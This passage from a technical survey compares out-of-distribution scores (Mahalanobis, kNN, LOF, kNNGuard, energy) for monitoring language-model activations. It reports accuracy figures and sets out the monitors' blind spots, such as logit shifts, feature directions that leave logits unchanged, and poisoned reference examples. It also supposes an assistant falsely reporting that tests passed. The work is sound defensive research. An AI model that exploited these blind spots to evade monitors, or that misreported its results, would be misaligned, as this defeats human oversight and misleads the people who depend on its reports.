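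The plain distance can also become a worse detector while the underlying model improves. In a network trained to classify bacterial DNA sequences, test accuracy rose from 82% to 86% between two points in training, but the distance's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.53. Operators should therefore retest the monitor after updating a model, even if the new model is better at its job.

### When vector length drives the score

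The most important known failure of the Mahalanobis distance concerns the norm (length) of a feature vector. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two strong image models trained to recognize the thousand ImageNet classes. SwinV2-B classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, and a version of ViT-B16 classified 84.5% correctly. The paper used the distance with each model to detect NINCO, a collection of photographs of objects outside those classes. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector missed 58.2% of the OOD images with SwinV2-B but only 31.3% with ViT-B16, even though SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier.

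The explanation lies in the Gaussian assumption. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all vectors have almost the same norm. For example, with 1,024 independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, the norm averages 32 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Müller and Hein compared the norms of SwinV2-B's actual features with those of samples from the fitted Gaussians, and the actual norms varied far more, both within and between classes. ViT-B16's norms were roughly what a Gaussian would produce.

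For SwinV2-B, the distance largely followed the norm, so images with longer feature vectors looked less familiar, whether or not they were OOD. Many of the OOD images had short vectors and were scored as normal. Müller and Hein confirmed the link by rescaling the OOD vectors. Lengthening them improved detection, and shortening them worsened it. The link also explains some errors on plain black or single-color images, which often produce small activations. In 17 tests with simple synthetic images, the distance missed at least 10% of the images in 10 tests with SwinV2-B and in 14 with another model.

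The fix is to divide every feature vector by its norm, so that all have length 1, before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. Müller and Hein tried it on 44 image models:

| Test | Miss rate with the plain distance | Miss rate with unit-length features |
|---|---|---|
| Average over five OOD datasets, 44 models | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| NINCO, 44 models | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| NINCO, SwinV2-B | 58.2% | 31.3% |
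| NINCO, ViT-B16 | 31.3% | 35.7% |

Scaling improved the five-dataset average for 41 of the 44 models. ViT-B16 was one of the exceptions, presumably because its norms needed no correction. SwinV2-B and the other model also passed all 17 tests with synthetic images. The gain is large for such a simple change, but the average detector still missed more than 40% of NINCO images at a 5% false alarm rate.

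Scaling also spread the false alarms across more classes. With SwinV2-B, the detector wrongly flagged normal images from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and from 728 after. If a monitor's false alarms were concentrated, some groups of users or kinds of task would trigger most of them.

### Results on language models

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) tested a Mahalanobis score as a way for an AI assistant to reject strange or harmful requests. The detector was a single Gaussian fitted to a dataset of requests for help, using one activation vector per prompt from a chosen layer. It then had to separate new requests of this kind from harmful prompts, although it was fitted without any harmful prompts.

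Lacking classes, they couldn't use the relative distance as it stood. They instead computed a second distance from only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which ignores correlations, and subtracted it:

score(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (x − μ).

In the two-dimensional example with correlated coordinates, (2, 2) and (2, −2) both have a diagonal distance of 8, so their "simplified relative" scores are about −4 and 72, respectively. With uncorrelated coordinates, the diagonal distance equals the full Mahalanobis distance, so every point scores zero, including (0, 5). The score is sensitive to broken correlations but can miss a value that is extreme on its own.

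In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the modified score beat the plain distance at every layer and model size tested. Detection improved with model size, and the middle layers worked best in the large models. The modified score's highest AUROC was about 0.85, on a model with 52 billion parameters. A linear classifier trained on the same kind of activations, with just 10 harmful prompts, did much better, reaching 0.94. With the same number of harmful prompts, the classifier reached 0.86 even on a model with 13 million parameters, about the same as the modified score's best result on a model 4,000 times larger.

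These results concern the user's requests, not the model's behavior, so flagging a harmful request would count as a success even if the model properly refused it. The harmful prompts also came from a separate dataset, so part of the 0.85 may reflect other differences between the two datasets.

Two later papers found that the modified score performed worse than the plain one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors and tried to detect when the models were making them. Across seven kinds of probe, average AUROC was 0.90–0.95 for the plain distance and 0.88–0.91 for the modified one. Much of the loss could come from a single task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another. With one kind of probe, AUROC on that task fell from 0.99 to 0.71, while it changed little on most others. In preliminary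 experiments, Johnston and colleagues also found that the modified score performed poorly compared with the plain one, but they gave no figures.

This is weaker evidence against the modified score than two independent failures would be. Both papers come from the research group EleutherAI, share an author and use similar tasks. Mallen and colleagues also computed distances between the outputs of probes at every layer rather than between raw activations. They describe the modification as subtracting the diagonal from the covariance matrix, which, taken literally, differs from subtracting one distance from another. Still, the gain Bai and colleagues saw on harmful requests did not appear in tests on models giving wrong answers, so the plain distance seems the safer default for monitoring behavior.

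Other findings from image models have been tested unevenly on language models. The relative distance helped on BERT, but the OOD inputs in that test were harmless requests of unfamiliar types. *How is BERT surprised?* cites a 2021 study by Podolskiy and colleagues in which the Mahalanobis distance beat softmax scores at recognizing out-of-domain text with transformer models. Müller and Hein's evidence on norms comes entirely from image models. Bai and colleagues' formula doesn't scale activations to unit length, so we can't tell from their results how much of the score came from the norm.

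A builder can check for this problem without examples of misbehavior by plotting the distances of held-out benign cases against the lengths of their activation vectors. If distance rises steadily with length, recomputing the score on unit-length vectors is worthwhile. This scaling discards the original length, which some kinds of misbehavior might change, so the builder may want to keep length as a separate score.

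## Scoring with nearest neighbors

Nearest-neighbor scoring compares a new activation vector directly with the stored examples, so normal data can form clusters of any number and shape. Sun and colleagues use this algorithm:

1. Run the model on n reference examples and take one activation vector from each.
2. Divide each vector by its length, so that all have length 1, and store the results.
3. For a new case, compute its vector and divide it by its length to get z.
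4. Compute the straight-line distance from z to every stored vector and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
5. Use the k-th distance, r_k(z), as the score.
6. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, chosen so that 95% of normal examples pass.

The method needs no training, no matrix inversion and no examples of misbehavior. Two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart, so ranking neighbors by distance gives the same order as ranking them by angle.

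For example, suppose the reference set holds four two-dimensional vectors, pointing at 0, 10, 20 and 90 degrees, and the vector for a new case points at 50 degrees.

| Stored vector | Angle from the new case | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 30° | 0.52 |
| 10° | 40° | 0.68 |
| 90° | 40° | 0.68 |
| 0° | 50° | 0.85 |

The score is 0.52 with k = 1 and 0.68 with k = 2. If the threshold is 0.5, both settings raise an alarm.

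Suppose the operator finds that the case was benign and adds it to the reference set. When another case arrives at 50 degrees, its nearest neighbor is at distance 0, so a monitor with k = 1 raises no alarm. With k = 2, the score is the distance to the second-nearest neighbor, the vector at 20 degrees. That distance is still 0.52, so the monitor keeps raising alarms for such cases until the operator adds a second example. In general, the reference set needs about k examples of a new kind of benign input before the alarms stop.

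A larger k therefore adapts more slowly but is safer against mistakes in the reference set. If the case at 50 degrees had been misbehavior added to the set by accident, that single example would have hidden every later case like it from a monitor with k = 1. A larger k also causes more false alarms on rare benign inputs. A harmless case at exactly 90 degrees scores 0 with k = 1 but 1.15 with k = 2, because only one stored example resembles it.

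### Choosing k

The best k depends on the size of the reference set. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. The best value was 1,000 with all the images stored and 10 with a random 1% of them, which is about 0.1% of the stored images in both cases. They used similar fractions for smaller datasets, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, each of which has 50,000 training images.

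A smaller reference set did practically as well, as long as k shrank with it. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector missed 54.3% of OOD images with 1% of the reference data and 54.7% with all of it. Using the average distance to the k nearest neighbors instead of the distance to the k-th neighbor also made little difference.

The same proportions would give a k between about 5 and 20 for a reference set of 5,000 conversations. This range is only a starting point, since the proportions come from image classifiers. Choosing k this way also means that benign conversations of a kind that makes up much less than 0.1% of the reference set will tend to look unfamiliar, however large the set is.

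### Results on images

Sun and colleagues compared kNN with the Mahalanobis distance on the same conventionally trained classifiers. The table gives miss rates at a 5% false alarm rate:

| Normal data | OOD data | Mahalanobis | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (iSUN) | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
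| CIFAR-10 | Places | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of the five | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet | Average of four datasets | 87.4% | 54.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance did better than kNN on three of the five test sets. kNN has the better average because the Mahalanobis distance did very badly on the other two. kNN's consistency is useful to an operator who doesn't know what misbehavior will look like, but the table doesn't show that kNN is better at detecting any particular kind of misbehavior.

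Scaling the feature vectors to unit length was essential. In a test on ImageNet, it lowered the miss rate from nearly 100% to 38.5%, because normal images had longer vectors and so lay far apart before scaling. Limiting unusually high activations lowered the miss rate further, to 26.5%.

These last figures come from a network trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes other classes away. This training reduced kNN's average miss rate on CIFAR-10 from 29.2% to 11.1%, about twice the gain from replacing the Mahalanobis distance with kNN. Near-OOD images remained difficult even with this training, and kNN still missed 38.8% of those from CIFAR-100. Someone monitoring a finished language model usually can't retrain it for this purpose.

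### What the optimality theorem assumes

Sun and colleagues also prove that kNN makes the same decisions as an estimated Bayes classifier, which accepts a case if its estimated probability of being normal is high enough. The proof treats the k-th distance as a measure of density. A share k/n of the stored vectors lies within distance r_k(z) of the new case, and dividing that share by the volume it occupies gives

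estimated p(z | normal) = k / (c · n · r_k(z)^(m − 1)),

where m is the number of features and c is a constant. The exponent is m − 1 because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. The larger the distance, the lower the density.

Turning this density into a probability that an input is normal requires a distribution for the OOD cases. Sun and colleagues assume that OOD cases are spread evenly wherever the density of normal data is below some cutoff, and that none occur where the density is higher. Under this assumption, the probability of being normal rises with the density, so a threshold on distance is equivalent to a threshold on probability.

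Outside the dense region, this is the same uniformity premise that supports density scores in general. Inside it, the assumption is stronger, because it gives every case a 100% probability of being normal. Misbehavior can easily violate this. For example, a coding assistant's false reports that tests passed may lie among honest ones. If one in ten reports there were false, the true probability of a normal case would be 90%. The kNN distance would still be as small as if every report were honest, and storing more honest reports would not fix this.

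The density estimate is also weaker than "optimal" suggests. Its convergence rate includes the term (k/n)^(1/(m − 1)), which has to shrink for the estimate to become accurate. For CIFAR-10, with k = 50, n = 50,000 and m = 512, the term is 0.987. Lowering it to 0.5 with the same k would take more than 10^155 images. Real features probably vary in far fewer than 512 directions, so the estimate is likely better than this implies, but the evidence for kNN comes from experiments.

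Companies train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of responses. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to find biased choices in such data, where the bad examples look ordinary. They took 15,000 comparisons and reversed 6.6% of the labels to favor longer responses in one experiment, and 4.2% to favor flattering responses in another. For the kNN score, they joined the activations for the chosen and rejected responses into one vector and measured its distance to a set of comparisons without the bias. They also tried influence functions, which estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the model's error on that unbiased set.

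| Score | AUROC, length bias | AUROC, flattery bias |
|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |

kNN did little better than guessing, even though the researchers chose the layer and k that gave it the highest AUROC. This is what one would expect, since reversing a label only swaps two ordinary responses and introduces no unusual content. Influence functions had the advantage of measuring an example's effect on the task rather than its familiarity. The experiment concerns training data rather than a deployed model's behavior, but a monitor faces the same difficulty if misbehavior consists of ordinary text in the wrong situation.

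### Why a later comparison favored Mahalanobis

Müller and Hein ranked the two distances in the opposite order. Across their 44 ImageNet models, kNN had an average miss rate of 48.9%, compared with 42.5% for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 34.9% for the version with unit-length features. The unit-length version beat kNN on all 44 models. On CIFAR-100, it beat kNN on seven of eight models and practically tied on the other.

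Part of the explanation is that Sun and colleagues scaled the features for kNN but apparently not for the plain Mahalanobis distance. That can't be all of it, because even without scaling, the Mahalanobis distance beat kNN on 35 of Müller and Hein's 44 models. Both papers tested a network design called ResNet-50, which allows a closer comparison:

| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | kNN | Plain Mahalanobis | Unit-length Mahalanobis |
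|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional training, Sun and colleagues | 54.7% | 87.4% | not tested |
| Conventional training, Müller and Hein | 67.8% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| Contrastive training, Sun and colleagues | 38.5% | not tested | 63.2% |
| Contrastive training, Müller and Hein | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |

The training of the network seems to matter most. Müller and Hein's two ResNet-50 models share a design and test sets, yet the plain Mahalanobis distance beat kNN by 18 points on one and lost by 48 on the other. Conventionally trained models also differ from each other. Müller and Hein's classified 80.9% of ImageNet images correctly and Sun and colleagues' only 75.1%, so the two must have learned somewhat different features. The papers also used different OOD images, and the CIFAR-10 results show that this alone can reverse the two methods' ranking.

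The 63.2% in the table comes from SSD+, a method that fits a Gaussian to each class. If SSD+ estimated a separate covariance matrix for each class, each estimate would have used only about 1,000 images for 2,048 features, too few to be reliable. This might explain why SSD+ did so much worse than Müller and Hein's version, which estimates one matrix from all the classes together.

Müller and Hein's method may lose its advantage in a language model monitor, because it relies on class labels, which conversations usually lack. *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (Gulati, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compared the two distances on text, using vectors from a small model called Sentence-BERT. At recognizing newsgroup posts on unfamiliar topics, kNN averaged an AUROC of 0.81 and the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.75, even though only the latter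 used topic labels. On two collections of customer requests, their AUROCs differed by at most 0.005.

A builder can compute both distances from the same stored activations and compare them on any verified incidents. kNN is the safer default when there are fewer than about ten reference examples per dimension, because the covariance matrix would be unreliable.

### Adjusting for local density

A kNN detector applies the same distance threshold everywhere, which is awkward if some normal data are much more varied than others. For example, an assistant might process nearly identical expense forms and also write fiction. A distance that is ordinary among the stories could be very unusual among the forms.

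The local outlier factor (LOF), which Markus Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, corrects for this in three steps:

1. For the new point p and each of its k nearest neighbors o, take the larger of two distances, the one from p to o and the one from o to its own k-th neighbor. This is the reachability distance, and using the larger value keeps very close neighbors from dominating the result.
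2. Average the reachability distances over the k neighbors. The inverse of the average is the local density of p.
3. Compute the local density of each neighbor in the same way, average these densities, and divide by the local density of p.

A result near 1 means p is about as isolated as its neighbors. A much larger result means p is much more isolated than they are.

Suppose the expense forms lie at 0, 1, 2, ..., 6 on a line, and the stories at 100, 110, 120, ..., 160. With k = 2, new cases at 10 and 125 both have a kNN distance of 5. The case at 10 has an average reachability distance of 4.5, while its two neighbors each have an average of 1.5, so its LOF is 4.5/1.5 = 3. The case at 125 and its two neighbors all have an average of 10, so its LOF is 1. LOF would therefore flag the strange form but not the story, whereas no kNN threshold could separate them.

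The same correction can cause false alarms when the reference set contains many near-duplicates. If a thousand stored prompts follow one template, a harmless rewording can be far from them relative to the distances between them and get a very high LOF.

Sun and colleagues found LOF much less effective than kNN on contrastively trained CIFAR-10 features. Its miss rate was 40.1%, against 11.1% for kNN, and its AUROC was 0.93, against 0.98. CIFAR-10 has equally large classes, and contrastive training makes them compact, so there may have been little difference in density for LOF to correct. Language model activations could vary more in density, and Johnston and colleagues' experiments on "quirky" models are a more relevant test.

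### Storing unsafe examples as well

A nearest-neighbor monitor can also use labeled examples of misbehavior. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, described a system of this kind in July 2026. It checks prompts using the activations of an unmodified language model and a small collection of safe and unsafe prompts. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, describes the standard setup, with 50 examples of each kind:

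1. Add an instruction asking the model to classify the prompt, and record the activations at the last token in nine evenly spaced layers.
2. Standardize each coordinate using the mean and standard deviation of the stored examples, and scale the vectors to unit length.
3. In each layer, find the 13 nearest of the 100 stored prompts. Each one votes for its own label, with a weight of one divided by its distance.
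4. Average the unsafe share of the vote across layers, with more weight on layers where the stored safe and unsafe prompts are better separated.
5. Hold a second vote using vectors from a separate sentence encoder. Use whichever vote is clearly more decisive, or blend the two if they are about equally so.

If 10 of 13 equally distant neighbors are unsafe, the score for that layer is 10/13, or 0.77. Because the collection has equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, this share is a rough estimate of p(x | bad) / (p(x | bad) + p(x | normal)). Ranking cases by that expression gives the same order as ranking them by the likelihood ratio. kNNGuard is therefore closer to known-misbehavior detection than to novelty detection.

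It also has the weakness of known-misbehavior detection. The vote depends on the neighbors' relative distances, not on how far away they all are. If the 13 nearest prompts are all safe, the score is 0 however far they are from the new prompt. An entirely new kind of attack could get the safest possible score if it happened to lie slightly nearer to the safe examples.

Abdelfattah and colleagues tested the system in six domains, including off-topic requests and security threats. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, matched or exceeded those of specially trained guard models. The system ran 2.7 times as fast as the best comparable guard model, and adapting it to a new domain took less than ten seconds once the labeled examples existed.

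Ronchetti found that the activation vote handles long inputs badly. He tested it on two models with about four billion parameters each, using stored examples of at most 256 tokens. When detecting harmful content, it had an average AUROC of 0.74 on prompts of up to 256 tokens but only 0.55 on prompts of more than 1,000. Activations at the last token shift as the input grows, so a long prompt has no good match among the short stored examples. Using a separate collection of long examples raised the AUROC on long prompts to 0.72. Reading the activations at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 0.83.

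The drop was larger, from 0.99 to 0.56, in a test of whether an accompanying document supported an answer. Using a collection of long examples raised the result only to 0.61. However, the short stored examples all came from one of the six source datasets, so the drop may reflect a change in subject as well as length.

A pure novelty detector would have a different problem with long inputs. In the document test, the average distance to the 13 nearest examples rose from 0.71 to 0.87 on one model as inputs became longer. A threshold set on short inputs could therefore flag many harmless long ones.

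*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* describes a parametric method that also compares prompts with known safe and unsafe examples, but uses the Mahalanobis distance.

### Reducing the cost of storage

Nearest-neighbor methods can need much more memory than a Gaussian. A million vectors of 4,096 numbers take 8.2 gigabytes at two bytes per number, or 16.4 gigabytes at four. kNNGuard stores vectors from nine layers for each of its 100 examples. Doing the same for a million examples would take 74 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The Gaussian's covariance matrix for one layer takes only 67 megabytes at four bytes per number, regardless of how many examples were used to fit it.

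Search time is less of a problem. Comparing one new vector with all one million takes about 4 billion multiplications, roughly half as many as an 8-billion-parameter language model needs to process one token. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet test, searching the full training set increased the time per image from 7.0 to 10.3 milliseconds, while the Mahalanobis distance took 35.8.

The simplest way to save memory is to store only a random sample of the vectors. If the 1% result from ImageNet held for a language model, 10,000 vectors would work as well as a million and take up 82 megabytes.

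Gulati and colleagues used NNK-Means, which replaces the examples with a smaller set of cluster centers. It approximates each new vector as a weighted sum of nearby centers, with no negative weights, and uses the approximation error as the score. A vector halfway between two centers can therefore have a low score even if it is not close to either. This lets fewer centers cover the normal data, but the method could miss an anomaly that falls between two groups of normal cases.

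NNK-Means reduced storage by up to 87%, and a version that removes rarely used centers reduced it by up to 97%. In seven tests on text, the AUROC of both versions stayed within 0.01 of full kNN's. Ordinary k-means clustering, which assigns each example to a single center, did about equally well, so a builder may not need the more complicated method.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) builds its collection in a single pass over a language model's activations. The first vector becomes an exemplar. Each later vector joins an existing exemplar if one lies within a fixed distance t, and otherwise becomes a new exemplar. With the four vectors from the opening example and t set to 15 degrees, the vector at 10 degrees would join the one at 0, leaving exemplars at 0, 20 and 90.

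The distance to the nearest exemplar can then serve as a novelty score. It is at least the distance to the nearest original example and, with straight-line distances, at most t larger, so the builder can choose how much accuracy to give up by setting t. The paper mentions this score as a by-product of a method for interpreting models that takes no extra work. Its main benchmark tests whether the exemplars can identify concepts in text, a different task from detecting misbehavior.

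Exemplars also bring back the problem with k = 1. A single bad example in the reference data can become an exemplar and stop the monitor from flagging anything near it. Counting how many examples joined each exemplar, and ignoring exemplars with fewer than k, would restore most of the protection while using almost no extra memory.

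## Scoring with energy and output confidence

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores compare activations with a reference set. The energy score needs only the logits of a classifier, one number per class. For logits z₁ to z_K, it is

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)).

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed scoring inputs by energy instead of the highest softmax probability, the confidence score that Hendrycks and Gimpel had used. Higher energy is supposed to mean a less familiar input.

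Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their level:

| Logits | Highest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 99.95% | −10.0 |
| 4, −4, −5 | 99.95% | −4.0 |

Subtracting 6 from each logit in the first row gives the second row. All three probabilities stay the same, but the energy rises by 6. Energy can help detect unfamiliar inputs if a familiar input produces strong evidence for some class, and so a large logit, while an unfamiliar one produces weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its confidence was 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

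### Results on image classifiers

Liu and colleagues tested the score on six OOD datasets. These are the average miss rates at a 5% false alarm rate:

| Normal data | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | Energy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.0% | 33.0% | 37.1% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4% | 73.6% | 54.0% | 47.6% |

Energy improved on softmax confidence without extra training, but the gain was much smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and the Mahalanobis distance did far better than energy on CIFAR-100. Even on CIFAR-10, energy raised average AUROC only from 0.91 to 0.92, and AUROC fell on textures and house numbers.

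For the last column, Liu and colleagues trained the network further, using outliers from a huge collection of web images. They penalized the network whenever a normal image had energy above one limit or an outlier had energy below another. As with outlier exposure, the result probably depends on the choice of outliers.

### What the level of the logits means

The theoretical case for energy is that it measures density. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed that the logits of any classifier can define one:

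p(x) = (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) / Z,

where Z is an unknown constant. Low energy then means high density by definition, but nothing guarantees that this density matches the data. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that adding the same number to every logit of an input leaves an ordinary classifier's predictions unchanged but changes the density. They therefore trained their network to fit the density as well.

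Liu and colleagues got better detection without training the classifier to model density. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the OOD data, energy from an ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.67 for the density that Grathwohl and colleagues trained. Energy's success on images therefore probably doesn't come from measuring density accurately.

A little algebra separates what energy takes from the probabilities from what it adds to them:

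E(x) = (average of log pₖ over the classes) − (average of zₖ over the classes).

In the example with three logits, the average log probability is −5.67 in both rows. The average logit is 4.33 in one row and −1.67 in the other, and this accounts for the whole difference in energy. The average log probability can be useful on its own, because it can still vary when the highest probability is always close to 100%. The average logit is harder to trust, because ordinary training doesn't determine it.

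### Energy from a probe

Many probes have a single logit z, which is high for misbehavior, and turn it into a probability with 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The energy of one logit is −log(exp(z)) = −z, so it adds no information to z. Because the sign is flipped, an alarm on high energy would flag the sessions that the probe rates as most clearly benign.

A probe with separate logits for "benign" and "misbehaving" has a different problem. The three probes below give exactly the same probabilities for every session, because the difference between their two logits is always z:

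| Logits (benign, misbehaving) | Energy at z = −4 | Energy at z = 0 | Energy at z = 4 | Sessions with the highest energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, z | −0.02 | −0.69 | −4.02 | Clearly benign |
| −z/2, z/2 | −2.02 | −0.69 | −2.02 | Uncertain |
| −z, 0 | −4.02 | −0.69 | −0.02 | Clearly misbehaving |

Energy would rank the sessions in three different ways, and the choice between them has nothing to do with familiarity.

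### Energy from next-token logits

A language model is a classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary, so one can compute an energy at every position and average these energies over the response. *D²HScore* (2025) includes this average as a baseline for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

The level of these logits is undetermined in the same way. Language models learn by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability they give to the correct next token. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) shows that adding a constant to all the logits changes neither this loss nor its gradient with respect to the logits. But it lowers the energy by that constant. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) gives a similar warning about a related score, the negative raw logit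 of each observed token, which can differ between two texts with the same softmax probability.

The constant can vary from one position to the next. A language model computes each token's logit by multiplying its final activation vector h by a stored vector for that token. If μ is the average of the stored vectors, the average logit is μ · h, which changes as h changes. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) describes removing this average by subtracting μ from every stored vector, which leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In the three-logit example, this would change both energies, −10 and −4, to −5.67. An energy monitor could therefore flag the original model but not the centered copy, or the reverse, even when both write exactly the same text.

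Developers also control the level, because very large logits can make training unstable. A common method, z-loss, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the energy, which pushes energy toward zero on the training text. Google used it for PaLM, and Stollenwerk and colleagues list OLMo and Chameleon among later models trained with it. Google's Gemma 2 instead squeezes every logit into the range −30 to 30.

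Z-loss trains energy toward zero, so energy far from zero might indicate text unlike the training data. This is a conjecture, because these papers study training stability rather than detection. A general-purpose model's training data also cover far more than one operator's normal traffic. Scores computed from token probabilities, such as perplexity, avoid the problem because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

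### Uncertainty about the label

Even if the level were meaningful, output scores would mostly measure a classifier's confidence in its choice of label. Li and colleagues argue that this is different from whether the input is OOD, and that confusing the two causes both false positives and false negatives.

Normal inputs can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct, and classifiers are less certain about them than about other ImageNet images. When Li and colleagues compared just these photographs with OOD images, output scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Ordinary text can be ambiguous in the same way. For example, many words could follow "My favorite color is", even though the phrase is familiar.

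OOD inputs can also get confident labels. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, then showed it dogs. It labeled many of the dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labeled real trucks. Larger models similarly could barely separate pictures of striped textures from ImageNet photographs. Across 14 ImageNet models and three OOD datasets, softmax confidence, energy and two other output scores each missed more than 60% of OOD images on average at a 5% false alarm rate.

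Their test on text used BART, a language model trained here to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither:

| OOD data | Miss rate, softmax confidence | Miss rate, energy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs based on image captions (SNLI) | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| Questions paired with Wikipedia sentences (QNLI) | 82.6% | 88.3% |

Raising alarms at random on 5% of inputs would miss 95%, so energy was no better than chance on the SNLI image captions. This is weaker evidence against energy than it may seem, because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data and is arguably a covariate shift that a good detector should ignore. But energy did worse than softmax confidence on the questions, which are a different task.

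### Changes that the last layer ignores

A classifier's last layer turns its features into logits, and it can discard information on the way. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024), in *FEVER-OOD*, show what this means for energy. Suppose the logits are Wh, where h is the feature vector and W is a matrix with one row per class. If δ is a change with Wδ = 0, then

W(h + δ) = Wh + Wδ = Wh,

so E(h + δ) = E(h).

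For example, suppose a classifier has three features and two classes, and its logits are the first two features. The feature vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 100) both give logits of 3 and 1, so they have the same energy, −3.13, and the same softmax confidence. No score computed from the logits alone can distinguish them, but a distance score could, because they are 100 units apart.

Such directions always exist when there are more features than classes. A classifier with 4,096 features and 20 classes has at least 4,096 − 20 = 4,076 independent directions that don't affect its logits. A language model usually has more tokens in its vocabulary than activation dimensions, so it may have no direction with zero effect on the logits. Isaac-Medina and colleagues show that some directions can still have very little effect on the logits, so moving along them barely changes the energy.

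One approach adds a layer that reduces the number of features before the last layer, along with training penalties that make the last layer more sensitive in its weakest directions. For one detector trained on CIFAR-10 with artificial outliers, the best combination reduced the miss rate from 33.3% to 25.5%. However, without the penalties, reducing the features to 10, one per class, raised the miss rate to 37.2%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, reducing the features to one per class lowered the miss rate from 40.0% to 35.6%.

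The extra layer can't remove the blind spot entirely. It is also linear, so reducing 512 features to 100 discards at least 412 directions. The gains may come partly from changes in the features the network learns. Developers can't count on such changes when they add an activation monitor to a finished language model.

### Evaluations from 2026

Recent tests on images suggest that energy's advantage over softmax confidence depends on the network. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, compared the scores on four ImageNet classifiers, averaging results on near and far OOD data:

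| Classifier | Design | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| RegNet | Convolutional | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Energy won on both convolutional networks and lost on both transformers. Most language models are transformers, but two image transformers are not enough to show that the architecture caused the difference. The kNN distance was more consistent, with an AUROC of at least 0.80 on all four networks.

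Which score works better can also depend on how the classifier learned its classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that when a classifier of bird species learned its classes in 5 stages, energy had an AUROC of 0.84 and softmax confidence 0.79. With 20 stages, energy fell to 0.73 while softmax confidence was 0.80. An operator who keeps adding classes to a monitor should therefore recheck which score works better.

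Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested a classifier with only five classes, four apple-leaf diseases and healthy leaves:

| Method | AUROC on flowers | AUROC on cars |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Energy | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Energy after fine-tuning with outliers | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Without fine-tuning, energy scores ranked flowers as more familiar than apple leaves, and detection of cars, which look nothing like leaves, was close to chance. Fine-tuning with 1,600 unrelated images greatly improved detection but slightly reduced accuracy on the leaves.

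The separate outputs improved detection without any outliers. Each class has its own probability, and the score is one minus the highest of them. Adding a constant to all the logits now changes every probability, so training constrains the logits' overall level. This may partly explain the improvement, although the result comes from one small study by a single researcher.

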